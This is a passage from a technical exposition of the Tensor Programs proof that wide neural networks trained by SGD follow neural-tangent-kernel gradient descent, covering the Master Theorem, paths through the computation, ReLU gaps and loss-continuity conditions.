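The copy must be there because the inner product of $a$ with $WW^\top a$ equals the squared length of $W^\top a$, which for large $n$ is close to the squared length of $a$. Pure noise would have almost no inner product with $a$. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, uses the same identity to explain the general rule. Multiplying a vector by $W$ gives a Gaussian part, computed as if $W$ and $W^\top$ were independent, plus a combination of the vectors to which the program had already applied $W^\top$ while computing that vector. Yang proves that no other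 correction is necessary.

### When is it safe to assume independence?

Researchers had for years computed gradients in wide networks by assuming that $W^\top$ in the backward pass is independent of $W$ in the forward pass. This gradient independence assumption is false, since the two matrices contain the same numbers. But *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that Jacot and colleagues implicitly relied on it to derive the infinite-width NTK, and that Yang later proved it gives the exact kernel for standard architectures.

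Treating $W$ and $W^\top$ as independent is a close approximation partly because, as *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) points out, any single coordinate of $Wx$ and any single coordinate of $W^\top x$ share only one matrix entry. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the mean-square error per coordinate at initialisation is of order $1/n$, uniformly over depth.

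But the assumption can fail even though each pair shares only one entry. Coordinate $i$ of $WW^\top a$ combines all $n$ coordinates of $W^\top a$, and each of these shares a different entry with row $i$ of $W$. Each overlap contributes $W_{ij}^2a_i$, which always has the sign of $a_i$, so the $n$ contributions add up to approximately $a_i$. As with the moves of the hidden units, each contribution is negligible but the total is of order 1.

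At initialisation, the random readout weights prevent this. The vector $b$ does depend on $W$, through the hidden values $h=Wz$, so $W^\top b$ might be expected to contain a copy of $z$. Its coordinate $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n W_{ij}\,v_i\,\phi'(h_i).$$

Every term contains a single factor $v_i$, which has mean zero and is independent of everything else in the sum. The overlaps between $W$ and $W^\top$ therefore have random signs and cancel. Yang turned this into an easily checked condition: the output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

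Yang also gave an example where the assumption fails. The network has two hidden layers, the second with $\phi(h)=h^2$, and its output is the plain average of the last layer, with no random readout weights. Suppose the input makes every coordinate of $z$ equal to 1. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$, so up to scaling the gradient at $z$ is $2W^\top h = 2W^\top Wz$. By the calculation above, its coordinates have mean 2, whereas the independence assumption gives a mean of 0.

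### Why it fails during training

After a training step, the readout weights no longer cancel the overlap. The second layer receives a multiple of $W D W^\top b(x_t)$, and the same expansion as before gives

$$\big(W D W^\top b(x_t)\big)_i \approx b_i(x_t)\,\mathbb E[D] + G_i,$$

where $\mathbb E[D]$ is the limiting average of the $D_j$ and $G_i$ is Gaussian noise. The first term contains one factor of $v_i$, inside $b_i$. The output multiplies it by $v_i$ again, and the average of $v_i^2$ is 1, not 0. The noise $G_i$ contains the readout weights of the other units but not $v_i$, so it averages out when the output multiplies it by $v_i$. What remains is

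$$-\chi_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\;\mathbb E[\phi'(g(x))\phi'(g(x_t))]\;\mathbb E[\phi'(h(x))\phi'(h(x_t))].$$

This is $-\chi_t$ times the first layer's share of the infinite-width NTK. Treating $W$ and $W^\top$ as independent would leave only the noise $G_i$ and omit the first layer's contribution to learning.

It may seem odd that the same assumption gives the right kernel but the wrong training step, since the kernel is supposed to describe the training step. In fact both calculations involve the same number,

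$$\frac1n\; b(x)^\top\, W D W^\top\, b(x_t),$$

but they group its factors differently. The kernel calculation takes the inner product of two gradients, so it pairs $W^\top b(x)$ with $W^\top b(x_t)$. Both vectors come from backward passes. The independence assumption replaces the backward matrix with a fresh one, but it uses the same fresh matrix for both inputs, so the overlap survives. The training calculation instead computes $W^\top b(x_t)$ in a backward pass and then multiplies by $W$ in a forward pass. Here the assumption replaces one matrix and not the other, and the overlap is lost.

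For the sine activation and the same two inputs as before, the two shares of the kernel are:

| Pair of inputs | Middle matrix | First layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two different inputs | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.264 |
| An input with itself | 0.307 | 0.403 | 0.711 |

The last row is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Because the readout is frozen, the last term of Jacot and colleagues' recursion drops out, and the totals agree with the rest. For a loss derivative of $-1$, the predicted change at the training input is 0.711, but it would be 0.307 under the independence assumption. Yang and Littwin say the assumption would imply that the output doesn't move at all. This would be true if only the first layer trained, but in their example the middle matrix trains too, and its contribution doesn't depend on the correction.

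In this network, the change in $z$ is proportional to $W^\top b$ at each coordinate. Yang and Littwin state the correction for any smooth function $\Phi$ that acts coordinatewise:

$$W\,\Phi(W^\top a) \approx G + a\,\mathbb E[\Phi'(W^\top a)].$$

This holds for the same reason as before. Coordinate $j$ of $W^\top a$ contains the term $W_{ij}a_i$, which changes $\Phi$ by about $\Phi' W_{ij}a_i$. Multiplying this change by $W_{ij}$ and summing over $j$ gives $a_i$ times the average slope of $\Phi$. When $\Phi$ is the identity, the slope is 1 and the formula reduces to $WW^\top a\approx G+a$.

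After the first step, $W$ is no longer the initial matrix, so Yang and Littwin write it as the initial matrix plus the updates so far. When these accumulated updates multiply the latest change in $z$, the result is smaller than the main terms by a factor of order $1/\sqrt n$, so it vanishes in the limit. The hidden values in both layers still move by only order $1/\sqrt n$ per step, and the averages that make up the kernel keep their initial limits. The correction term also keeps its initial size, so the first layer contributes the same share of the kernel at every step.

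## How does the proof reach every architecture at once?

The calculation for two hidden layers depended on knowing exactly where the matrix $W$ and its transpose appeared. A network with fifty layers, skip connections and shared weights would need a far longer calculation, and each new architecture would need its own. Yang and Littwin instead write the whole training run as one computation in a small formal language. A single theorem gives the infinite-width limit of any computation in that language, so they only need to check that the limit is kernel gradient descent.

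### The language

A Tensor Program starts from random $n\times n$ matrices and random vectors of length $n$, and produces new vectors one at a time. Yang allows two instructions in the basic language:

- **Matrix multiplication.** Multiply a vector by one of the initial matrices or by its transpose.
- **Coordinatewise function.** Combine vectors $a^1,\dots,a^k$ into a new vector whose coordinate $i$ is $\psi(a^1_i,\dots,a^k_i)$, with the same function $\psi$ at every coordinate.

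The forward pass of a fully connected network alternates between matrix multiplication and coordinatewise functions. Skip connections add two vectors, which is also a coordinatewise function. Backpropagation uses the same two kinds of operation, since it multiplies by $W^\top$ and then multiplies each coordinate by the slope $\phi'(h_i)$.

The extended language has a third instruction, which averages $\psi(a^1_i,\dots,a^k_i)$ over all $n$ coordinates to produce a scalar. Later coordinatewise functions can take these scalars as extra arguments. Some architectures use averages in their forward pass, for example to normalise a layer, and training any architecture requires them because the network's output and the loss derivative are scalars.

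The entries of each initial matrix are independent normal variables whose variance is a fixed multiple of $1/n$. The initial vectors are jointly normal at each coordinate, and different coordinates are independent. Any initial scalar must converge to a fixed number as $n$ grows.

The program's initial vectors are the first layer's hidden values rather than the network's inputs, because the input dimension stays fixed as the network widens. For example, two inputs of unit length with inner product 0.5 give two initial vectors with correlation 0.5 at each coordinate.

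### The Master Theorem

When $n$ is large, the coordinates of any vector $a$ in the program look like independent draws from a single distribution. Write $Z^a$ for a random variable with this distribution. The variables for different vectors can be correlated, as those for $h$ and $\phi(h)$ clearly are. The Master Theorem states that, for any fixed collection of vectors in the program,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(a^1_i,\dots,a^k_i)\;\to\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^{a^1},\dots,Z^{a^k})$$

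almost surely. Every scalar in the program converges to the number that the same substitution gives.

The $Z$ variables follow mechanically from the program's text. For an initial vector, $Z$ has the distribution of its coordinates. A coordinatewise function acts on $Z$ directly, so $Z^{\psi(a)}=\psi(Z^a)$. A matrix product has two parts,

$$Z^{Wa}=\hat Z^{Wa}+\dot Z^{Wa}.$$

The first part is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance with other products of the same matrix is

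$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Z^{Wa},\hat Z^{Wc})=\mathbb E[Z^aZ^c]$$

when the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$. Gaussian parts from different matrices are independent, and for this purpose $W$ and $W^\top$ count as different matrices. The second part is the correction for the fact that they contain the same numbers:

$$\dot Z^{Wa}=\sum_c Z^c\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial Z^a}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top c}}\right].$$

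The sum is over the vectors $c$ for which the program used $W^\top c$ to compute $a$. For $WW^\top c$, the derivative is 1, so the correction is $Z^c$, the copy of the original vector from the last section.

Using a matrix twice without its transpose needs no correction. If $a$ is an initial vector, the products $Wa$ and $WWa$ have covariance $\mathbb E[Z^{Wa}Z^a]=0$, so at large width the second multiplication behaves like multiplication by an independent copy of $W$. This makes the forward pass of a recurrent network easy to analyse, even though every step uses the same weights.

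Yang proves the theorem by induction, adding one vector at a time. Suppose the program is about to compute $Wa$. Every earlier product with $W$ or $W^\top$ puts a linear constraint on $W$. Given these constraints, $W$ is distributed as a fixed matrix plus a fresh Gaussian matrix restricted to the directions the constraints leave free. The fixed part turns $a$ into a combination of earlier vectors, and the fresh part turns it into noise. A law of large numbers over the noise reduces any average involving the new vector to an average over the old ones, which converges by the induction hypothesis. Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari had earlier used the same idea to study message-passing algorithms, where a correction that comes from the fixed part is called the Onsager term.

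The number of instructions must stay fixed as $n$ grows, so that the constraints use up only a fixed number of the $n$ directions. The number of training steps must therefore stay fixed too.

In the basic language, the coordinatewise functions can have jumps, as long as they grow no faster than a polynomial. When the functions also depend on scalars, a jump can make the predicted limit wrong. For example, suppose the scalar is $\theta=1/n$ and the function equals 1 when $\theta a_i\neq0$ and 0 otherwise. Its average over the coordinates of a Gaussian vector $a$ is 1 at every finite width $n$, but at the limiting value $\theta=0$ the function is 0 everywhere. The version of the theorem that Yang and Littwin use therefore requires pseudo-Lipschitz functions, whose change between two points is at most the distance between them times a polynomial in their sizes. Functions of scalars alone, such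 as the loss derivative, only have to be continuous.

### Writing SGD as one program

Hidden values move by order $1/\sqrt n$ in each training step, so their movement would disappear from the limit if the program recorded it directly. The program instead contains the scaled change

$$\delta h_{t+1}=\sqrt n\,(h_{t+1}-h_t),$$

whose coordinates are of order 1. It scales gradients in the same way, with $dh=\sqrt n\,\partial f/\partial h$. (In the last section this vector was called $b$.)

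The table below lists the first training step of the two-hidden-layer network when only the middle matrix trains. A tilde marks the input whose output we track, and vectors without a tilde belong to the training input. The vector $r=\phi(h)$ is the last hidden layer, so the output is $v\cdot r/\sqrt n$.

| Quantity | Formula | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer activations | $z=\phi(g)$, $\tilde z=\phi(\tilde g)$ | Coordinatewise |
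| Second-layer hidden values | $h=Wz$, $\tilde h=W\tilde z$ | Matrix multiplication |
| Loss derivative | $\chi=\mathcal L'(f)$ | Function of a scalar |
| Scaled gradient | $dh_i=v_i\,\phi'(h_i)$ | Coordinatewise |
| Overlap of the activations | $\theta=z\cdot\tilde z/n$ | Average |
| Change in hidden values | $\delta\tilde h=-\chi\,\theta\,dh$ | Coordinatewise, with scalars |
| Change in the last layer | $\delta\tilde r=\sqrt n\,[\phi(\tilde h+\delta\tilde h/\sqrt n)-\phi(\tilde h)]$ | Coordinatewise, with a scalar |
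| Change in the output | $v\cdot\delta\tilde r/n$ | Average |

In the second-to-last row, the width enters the program as the scalar $1/\sqrt n$. As this scalar goes to 0, the formula becomes the derivative $\phi'(\tilde h)\,\delta\tilde h$. The Master Theorem therefore covers the last section's informal Taylor expansion as an ordinary case.

Reading off the limits from top to bottom gives an output change of

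$$-\mathring\chi\;\mathbb E[Z^zZ^{\tilde z}]\;\mathbb E[\phi'(Z^h)\phi'(Z^{\tilde h})],$$

which is $-\mathring\chi$ times the middle matrix's share of the kernel. For the sine network and its two inputs, that share was 0.127.

From the second step on, the network multiplies by a trained matrix, but the program never needs this matrix as a separate object. Each SGD step changes $W$ by a sum of outer products of vectors that the program already contains, so multiplying by the change only takes an average and a rescaling. For any product $g=Wh$ in the network, the scaled change is

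$$\delta\tilde g_{t+1}=W\,\delta\tilde h_{t+1}\;-\;\chi_t\sum dg'_t\,\frac{h'_t\cdot\tilde h_t}{n}\;-\;\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{s\le t}\chi_s\sum dg'_s\,\frac{h'_s\cdot\delta\tilde h_{t+1}}{n}.$$

The unlabelled sums run over every place $g'=Wh'$ where the network uses $W$, since a shared matrix receives a gradient from each. The last term has a factor $1/\sqrt n$ and vanishes in the limit. Gradients at later steps follow the same pattern with $W^\top$.

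### Fixing the initial outputs

The first loss derivative depends on the network's random initial output, but scalars in a program must converge to fixed numbers.

This is why Yang and Littwin condition on the initial outputs at the $D$ inputs of interest. Let $R$ be the $n\times D$ matrix of last hidden vectors, $f_0$ the list of chosen outputs and $v'$ a fresh draw of the readout weights. Conditionally on $f_0$ and $R$, the readout weights have the same distribution as

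$$\hat v=v'+R\,\Sigma^{+}\left(\frac{f_0}{\sqrt n}-\mu\right),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{R^\top R}{n},\quad \mu=\frac{R^\top v'}{n},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$, or its pseudo-inverse if $\Sigma$ is singular. The $\mu$ term removes whatever output $v'$ would have produced, and the $f_0$ term puts the chosen output in its place.

Suppose a network with 10,000 units has one input, whose last hidden vector $r$ has mean square 1. To make the initial output exactly 3, the formula adds $0.03\,r_i$ to each readout weight, along with a term of typical size $0.01\,r_i$ that cancels the old output. These shifts are small compared with the weights, which have standard deviation 1. They still determine the output because each shift is proportional to $r_i$, so their contributions add up across all 10,000 units. The $0.03\,r_i$ shifts together add $0.03\times10{,}000/\sqrt{10{,}000}=3$.

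As $n$ grows, both coefficients go to zero, so $Z^{\hat v}=Z^v$. The program can therefore use $\hat v$ from the first backward pass onward, with the initial outputs as given numbers, and have the same limits as with $v$. This works because computing $R$ doesn't involve the readout weights.

### Taking the limit

With all of training in a program, the Master Theorem gives the limits. As in the small networks, the movement of the hidden values vanishes, so $Z^{h_t}=Z^{h_0}$. The same holds for the scaled gradients. The scaled changes themselves satisfy

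$$Z^{\delta\tilde g_{t+1}}=Z^{W\delta\tilde h_{t+1}}-\mathring\chi_t\sum Z^{dg'}\,\mathbb E[Z^{h'}Z^{\tilde h}],$$

and the output changes by $\mathbb E[Z^vZ^{\delta\tilde r_{t+1}}]$. The only things that vary from one step to the next are the training input and the loss derivative. It is therefore enough to show, for a single step, that $\mathbb E[Z^vZ^{\delta\tilde r_{t+1}}]$ equals $-\mathring\chi_t\mathring K(x,x_t)$.

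### Paths through the computation

A matrix in a large network can affect the output by many routes, which Yang and Littwin call paths. A path starts at a vector that a trained matrix multiplies and follows the computation to the readout, alternating between matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions. A change at the start of a path travels forward along it to the output, and backpropagation carries the gradient along the same path in reverse.

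The kernel is a sum over pairs of paths. Yang had already written each matrix's share as a sum over pairs of places where the network uses it,

$$\sum_{g=Wh}\;\sum_{g'=Wh'}\frac{d\tilde g\cdot dg'}{n}\;\frac{\tilde h\cdot h'}{n},$$

with one use on each of the two inputs. Each gradient is in turn a sum over the paths from that use to the readout, so multiplying out gives one term for each pair of paths. In the limit, a pair contributes only if both paths go through the same matrices in the same order. Yang and Littwin call two such paths isomorphic and write $p\cong q$. The coordinatewise functions along them can differ. The contribution of a matched pair is

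$$\langle p,q\rangle=\mathbb E[Z^{p_0}Z^{q_0}]\;\prod\mathbb E[\text{slope along }p\times\text{slope along }q],$$

where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting vectors and the product has one factor for each coordinatewise function after them.

The two-hidden-layer network with a frozen readout has one path for each trained matrix. The path for the middle matrix starts at $z$ and contributes the 0.127 above. The path for the first layer starts at the input and passes through both layers, which adds one more average of slopes. It contributes the other 0.137.

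To see a mismatched pair vanish, add a second matrix $B$ beside $W$, so that the readout takes $\phi(Wz)+\phi(Bz)$. The first layer now has two paths to the output, one through $W$ and one through $B$. If $b$ and $c$ are the gradients arriving at the two branches and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of first-layer slopes, the mixed pair contributes

$$\frac1n\,b^\top W D B^\top c=\frac1n\sum_{i,j,k}b_i\,W_{ij}\,D_j\,B_{kj}\,c_k.$$

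The sum has $n^3$ terms of order $1/n^2$ with random signs, so it is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If both paths go through $W$, the squared entries $W_{ij}^2$ keep the sum at order 1, as they did for $WW^\top a$.

### A recurrent example

Shared weights allow a path to match one that runs through a different part of the network. Take a recurrent network that reads three items and adds up its last two states:

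$$s_1=\phi(u_1),\quad s_2=\phi(Ws_1+u_2),\quad s_3=\phi(Ws_2+u_3),\quad f=\frac{v\cdot(s_2+s_3)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input layer's response to item $t$, and only $W$ trains. There are three paths:

- Path A goes from $s_1$ through $W$ to $s_2$ and then to the readout.
- Path B goes from $s_2$ through $W$ to $s_3$ and then to the readout.
- Path C goes from $s_1$ through $W$ to $s_2$, through $W$ again to $s_3$, and then to the readout.

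Paths A and B each use $W$ once, so they match each other as well as themselves. Path C uses it twice and matches only itself. To get simple numbers, let $\phi$ be the identity, so that every slope is 1, and let all three items be the same vector of length 1. The contributions to the kernel between this sequence and itself are then:

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
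| **Path B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Path C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2 is the mean square of $s_2$, which is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 1. The total is 6. If each step had its own matrix, paths A and B would no longer match, and the total would be 4. So sharing the weights changes the kernel, but the same argument still applies.

### The induction

The last step is to show that training produces exactly this sum over matched pairs. Yang and Littwin prove a formula for the change in every vector $g=Wh$ that comes out of a matrix multiplication:

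$$Z^{\delta\tilde g_{t+1}}=\text{Gaussian part}\;-\;\mathring\chi_t\sum_{p\text{ ending at }g}\;\sum_{q\cong p}\langle p,q\rangle\,Z^{dq_{\text{end}}}.$$

Here the paths may stop partway through the network. Path $p$ runs on the input we are following, and path $q$ runs on the training input. The scaled gradient at the vector where $q$ stops is $dq_{\text{end}}$. The Gaussian part is a combination of the variables $\hat Z^{Wa}$ for various vectors $a$.

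The induction follows the order of the forward pass. The formula holds for the initial vectors because no paths end at them and they don't change, since the input layer is frozen in the main proof.

Suppose the formula holds for everything before a later product $g=Wh$. The change in $g$ has two sources. The update to $W$ accounts for the shortest paths, those with a single multiplication. The change in $h$, multiplied by $W$, must account for all the longer ones.

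By the induction hypothesis, the change in $h$ contains gradients at the ends of the matched paths $q$. Backpropagation computed each of these gradients by multiplying later gradients by transposed matrices. When $W$ multiplies the change in $h$, a term gets a correction only if its transposed matrix is $W^\top$, which means that $q$ continues through $W$, just as $p$ does on its way to $g$. Every other term leaves only Gaussian noise. The surviving pairs are therefore the old matched pairs with $W$ added to both paths, and the correction provides the extra average of slopes required in $\langle p,q\rangle$.

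The readout multiplies the formula by $Z^v$ and takes the average. The Gaussian part averages to zero because it is independent of $Z^v$ and has mean zero. The gradient at the end of each complete path contains one factor of $Z^v$, and $\mathbb E[(Z^v)^2]=1$. The result is $-\mathring\chi_t$ times the sum of $\langle p,q\rangle$ over all matched pairs, which is $-\mathring\chi_t\mathring K(x,x_t)$.

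Mismatched pairs disappear from the kernel calculation because different matrices have uncorrelated Gaussian parts. They disappear from the training step because a matrix has no correction unless its own transpose appeared earlier. The same pairs therefore remain in both calculations, whatever the architecture.

### Averages inside the network

The argument so far assumes that the forward pass uses only the basic language. Suppose the forward pass also computes an average $m$ of some function of a hidden vector, and a later layer uses $m$ in $z=\psi(y;m)$. Normalisation layers do this when they divide a vector by the size of its coordinates.

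Yang and Littwin show that $m$ acts as a constant in the limit. In the forward direction, $m$ keeps its initial limit for the same reason as the kernel does. In the backward direction, the gradient with respect to $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial m}=\frac1n\sum_i dz_i\,\frac{\partial\psi(y_i;m)}{\partial m}.$$

Every $dz_i$ is linear in the readout weights, which have mean zero, so the right side converges to 0. The gradient $\partial f/\partial m$ can stay of order 1, but it is spread over the $n$ coordinates that $m$ averages, so the gradient each coordinate receives through $m$ is smaller than its usual gradient by a factor of order $1/\sqrt n$. A path through $m$ therefore contributes nothing to the kernel, and the path argument applies as if $m$ were part of the fixed function $\psi$.

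For example, root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. If the coordinates are sines of standard normal variables, their mean square tends to 0.432. In the limit, the layer multiplies the vector by $1/\sqrt{0.432}\approx1.52$ throughout training. This factor can differ between inputs.

Batch normalisation averages each unit over the examples in a batch rather than over the width, so in a Tensor Program it is a coordinatewise function of several vectors, one for each example. Gradients pass through it as usual. Attention scores, by contrast, are averages over the width, which matters for transformers.

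### Which cases have a full proof?

Yang and Littwin write out the complete induction only for a restricted setting, where only the $n\times n$ matrices train, the forward pass never uses both a matrix and its transpose, and the output is a single number. The last hidden vector must also come straight from a matrix multiplication, and the network can't contain averages. Even a one-hidden-layer network isn't usefully covered, because it has no $n\times n$ matrix and so nothing in it would train.

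An appendix relaxes these restrictions one at a time:

| Relaxation | What the appendix provides |
|---|---|
| Training the input and readout layers | The new readout term and a wider definition of paths |
| A matrix and its transpose in the forward pass | The extra terms, and a brief reason why they vanish |
| Several outputs and larger batches | A remark that only the notation changes |
| A coordinatewise function just before the readout | A short calculation |
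| Averages in the forward pass | The freezing argument, in outline |

Ordinary networks need several of these relaxations at once, and the appendix doesn't include a combined proof. Most of the omitted work looks routine, because the Master Theorem already covers the unrolled program in every case and only the program's limit remains to be identified.

The proof sketch for the transpose case relies on gradient independence, but Yang's condition for that assumption excludes networks that use both a matrix and its transpose. The terms in question still vanish, because flipping the sign of every readout weight reverses the gradients but leaves the forward pass unchanged. Any average that multiplies one gradient by forward quantities must therefore be zero. Few networks need this case, though some autoencoders with tied weights do.

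A more important gap is that the proof doesn't cover ReLU. Theorem 5.3 requires only that the derivatives of the coordinatewise functions grow no faster than a polynomial, which is true of ReLU. But backpropagation puts the derivative itself into the program, and the proof assumes that this derivative is pseudo-Lipschitz. ReLU's derivative isn't, because it jumps from 0 to 1. Yang and Littwin (2023) state the stronger assumption explicitly in *Tensor Programs IVb*, which extends the limit to any architecture under a broad family of optimisers. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes ReLU but expect their theorems to hold for it anyway. The finite-width theorems of Du and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and colleagues support this expectation, since they cover ReLU directly.

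## Why must the derivative of the loss be continuous?

The loss enters the proof only through the scalar $\chi_t$, the loss derivative $\mathcal L_t'$ evaluated at the current output. The loss can therefore prevent the limit from holding only if $\chi_t$ fails to converge as the network widens, and a continuous derivative rules this out.

### From one step to the next

Suppose that after $t$ steps the outputs converge to $\mathring f_t$. If $\mathcal L_t'$ is continuous, $\chi_t$ converges to $\mathcal L_t'(\mathring f_t(x_t))$. The next change in the output is $\chi_t$ times quantities that converge to the kernel, so the outputs after $t+1$ steps converge too.

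The first step doesn't need continuity because Yang and Littwin hold the initial outputs fixed, which makes the first loss derivative the same at every width. From the second step on, the program applies $\mathcal L_t'$ to an output that is only close to its limit, so a jump in $\mathcal L_t'$ at that limit could keep the loss derivative from converging.

The argument doesn't require a convex or bounded loss, and the derivative can grow at any speed. For example, with the loss $\tfrac14(f-y)^4$, kernel value 1, learning rate 1 and an initial error of 3, each step replaces the error $e = f-y$ with $e-e^3$, so the error goes from 3 to $-24$ to 13,800. A wide enough network still follows these values, but the width has to be very large because a deviation of 0.01 after the first step grows to about 17 after the second.

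Coordinatewise functions must satisfy a growth condition because the program averages them over $n$ coordinates, and a few large coordinates can dominate an average. For example, the average of $e^{a_i^2}$ over $n$ standard normal coordinates grows without bound as $n$ increases. A continuous function of a scalar doesn't need this condition because the scalar approaches a single number as $n$ increases, and a continuous function is bounded near any number.

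### The printed condition

Theorem 5.3 as printed requires only that the loss be continuous, which is too weak. Absolute error $|f-y|$ is continuous, but its derivative jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at the label, and some continuous functions have no derivative anywhere. The proof uses a continuous derivative, as stated in the appendix remark after the Master Theorem's assumptions, so the wording in Theorem 5.3 is probably a slip.

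In their 2023 paper, Yang and Littwin replace the loss derivative with an "error signal", a function of the current outputs that doesn't have to be the derivative of any loss. This lets them cover some reinforcement learning and online learning. They require the error signal to be pseudo-Lipschitz, which is stronger than continuous. This excludes some losses with continuous derivatives, such as the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, whose derivative grows too fast, and $|f-y|^{3/2}$, whose derivative is infinitely steep at the label. The 2021 proof covers both losses.

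Most common losses meet either condition. In the table, $y$ is the label, which is 1 or $-1$ for the logistic and hinge losses.

| Loss | Derivative with respect to the output | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ | $f-y$ | Yes |
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ | $-y/(1+e^{yf})$ | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | Predicted probabilities minus the correct ones | Yes |
| Huber (squared for small errors, linear for large ones) | $f-y$, cut off at $\pm\delta$ | Yes |
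| Squared hinge, $\tfrac12\max(0,1-yf)^2$ | $-y\max(0,1-yf)$ | Yes |
| Absolute error, $\lvert f-y\rvert$ | $-1$ below the label, 1 above it | No |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-yf)$ | $-y$ if $yf<1$, 0 if $yf>1$ | No |

The Huber loss meets this requirement because its derivative has corners but no jumps. Cross-entropy causes a separate difficulty when training time is unlimited, because its derivative never reaches zero. The table covers only the loss, and kinks in the activation function are a different problem.

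### A failure with absolute error

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose we train all the weights of the one-hidden-layer sine network from earlier on a single input of length 1, with a label of 1, absolute error as the loss and a learning rate of 1. The limiting kernel between this input and itself is exactly 1. We subtract the network's initial function from its output, which makes the output start at exactly 0 without changing its gradients.

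In the kernel recursion, the first loss derivative is $-1$, so the output rises from 0 to 1, which is exactly the label, where the derivative jumps. Software usually sets the derivative to 0 there, so the recursion then stays at 1.

A finite network misses the label slightly, because its empirical kernel differs from 1 by a random amount with standard deviation of about $0.94/\sqrt n$. If the output is just above 1, the loss derivative is 1 and the second step takes it back to about 0. If the output is just below 1, the loss derivative is $-1$ and the second step takes it to about 2. The table shows networks one standard deviation above and below:

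| Width | Output after step 1 | Output after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.09 or 0.91 | About 0 or 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.009 or 0.991 | About 0 or 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0009 or 0.9991 | About 0 or 2.00 |

As width increases, the first output gets closer to 1, but at any large width it is above 1 for about half of all networks and below 1 for the rest. If one network grows by adding units, its first output keeps crossing 1, so its output after two steps never converges. Choosing a different value for the derivative at the label wouldn't help, because no single value can make the recursion give both 0 and 2.

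A continuous derivative restores convergence as width grows, but convergence is slow if the derivative changes steeply. With a rescaled Huber loss whose derivative rises from $-1$ to 1 as the output goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the recursion again reaches 1 and stays there. If a network's output is one standard deviation above the label after the first step, its output after the second step is about 0.06 at width 10,000, 0.91 at width 1,000,000 and 0.99 at width 100,000,000.

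Gradient flow also avoids the failure, even with absolute error. The output rises to 1 and stops there, because the flow moves it toward 1 from either side.

### Why the jump is usually harmless

The example needed an output that started at exactly 0 and a step of the right size. With a learning rate of 0.3 instead, the recursion gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. It never reaches the label, and a wide enough network follows it for any fixed number of steps.

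Continuity only matters near the outputs that the recursion produces. If none of these outputs is at a jump, we can replace the loss derivative with a continuous function that differs from it only very close to the jumps. The theorem then applies to training with this function. Once the network is wide enough, its outputs stay outside the region where the two functions differ, so the modified training run and the original are identical.

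An ordinary network also starts from a random function, so its limiting output exactly equals the label with probability zero. The limiting output is the initial output plus one kernel term for each step, and with absolute error the loss derivative in every term is $-1$, 0 or 1. Since the data and the kernel are fixed, the sum of these terms has only finitely many possible values. The output can therefore equal the label only if $\mathring f_0(x_t)$ is one of finitely many numbers, which has probability zero for a normal variable with positive variance. The same argument works for the hinge loss.

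Even with the random start restored in the sine example, some finite-width networks are still updated in the wrong direction at the second step. This can happen when the starting output is close to 0 or 2. A rough calculation suggests that it affects about 1 in 200 networks of width 10,000 and about 1 in 2,000 of width 1,000,000. The number of starting values that cause such errors can double with every step, so longer runs have more chances to go wrong.

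This argument depends on the derivative taking finitely many values. The derivative of the squared loss takes infinitely many, and with kernel value 1 and learning rate 1, one step moves every starting output exactly to the label. If the next step used absolute error on the same example, the output would be at the jump in that loss's derivative with probability 1.

### Hinge loss and support vector machines

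The hinge loss is best known from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. An SVM is linear in the features of some kernel $K$, with output $g(x)=\beta\cdot\Phi(x)$. The soft-margin version allows some violations of the margin and minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\beta\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,g(x_i)\big).$$

Gradient flow on this objective gives

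$$\frac{dg(x)}{dt}=-g(x)+C\sum_{i:\,y_ig(x_i)<1}y_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The sum is kernel gradient descent with the hinge loss, and the term $-g(x)$ comes from the penalty on $\beta$. (At the jump, training uses a subgradient, meaning any value between the slopes on the two sides.)

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, argued that a wide network follows the same equation as the SVM, with the NTK as its kernel. They trained the network on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared size of its readout weights. The output is linear in these weights, so the penalty adds a term $-f(x)$, as in the SVM's equation. If the kernel also stays fixed, the two equations are identical. They made the same argument for other penalised losses, including the squared and logistic losses.

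They tested this by training three-layer ReLU networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. As in the absolute-error example, they subtracted the initial outputs so that training started at zero. With full-batch training on 128 images, the outputs of a network of width 10,000 closely followed those of the SVM, while those of a network of width 900 followed them less closely. They also compared the network and the SVM under stochastic training, using batches of 64 from all 12,665 training images of the two digits. Starting at zero removes the randomness that makes outputs unlikely to land exactly on the margin, but sums of kernel values from real images are also unlikely to land exactly there.

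The theory is less secure than these experiments suggest. Chen and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for the constancy of the kernel, but that theorem assumes the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. A penalty strong enough to produce the term $-f(x)$ multiplies every readout weight by about $e^{-t}$, which moves the weights far outside that region. The gradients of all the lower layers are proportional to the readout weights, so the lower layers' contribution to the kernel shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. Yang and Littwin also note that weight decay generally makes the kernel change from step to step.

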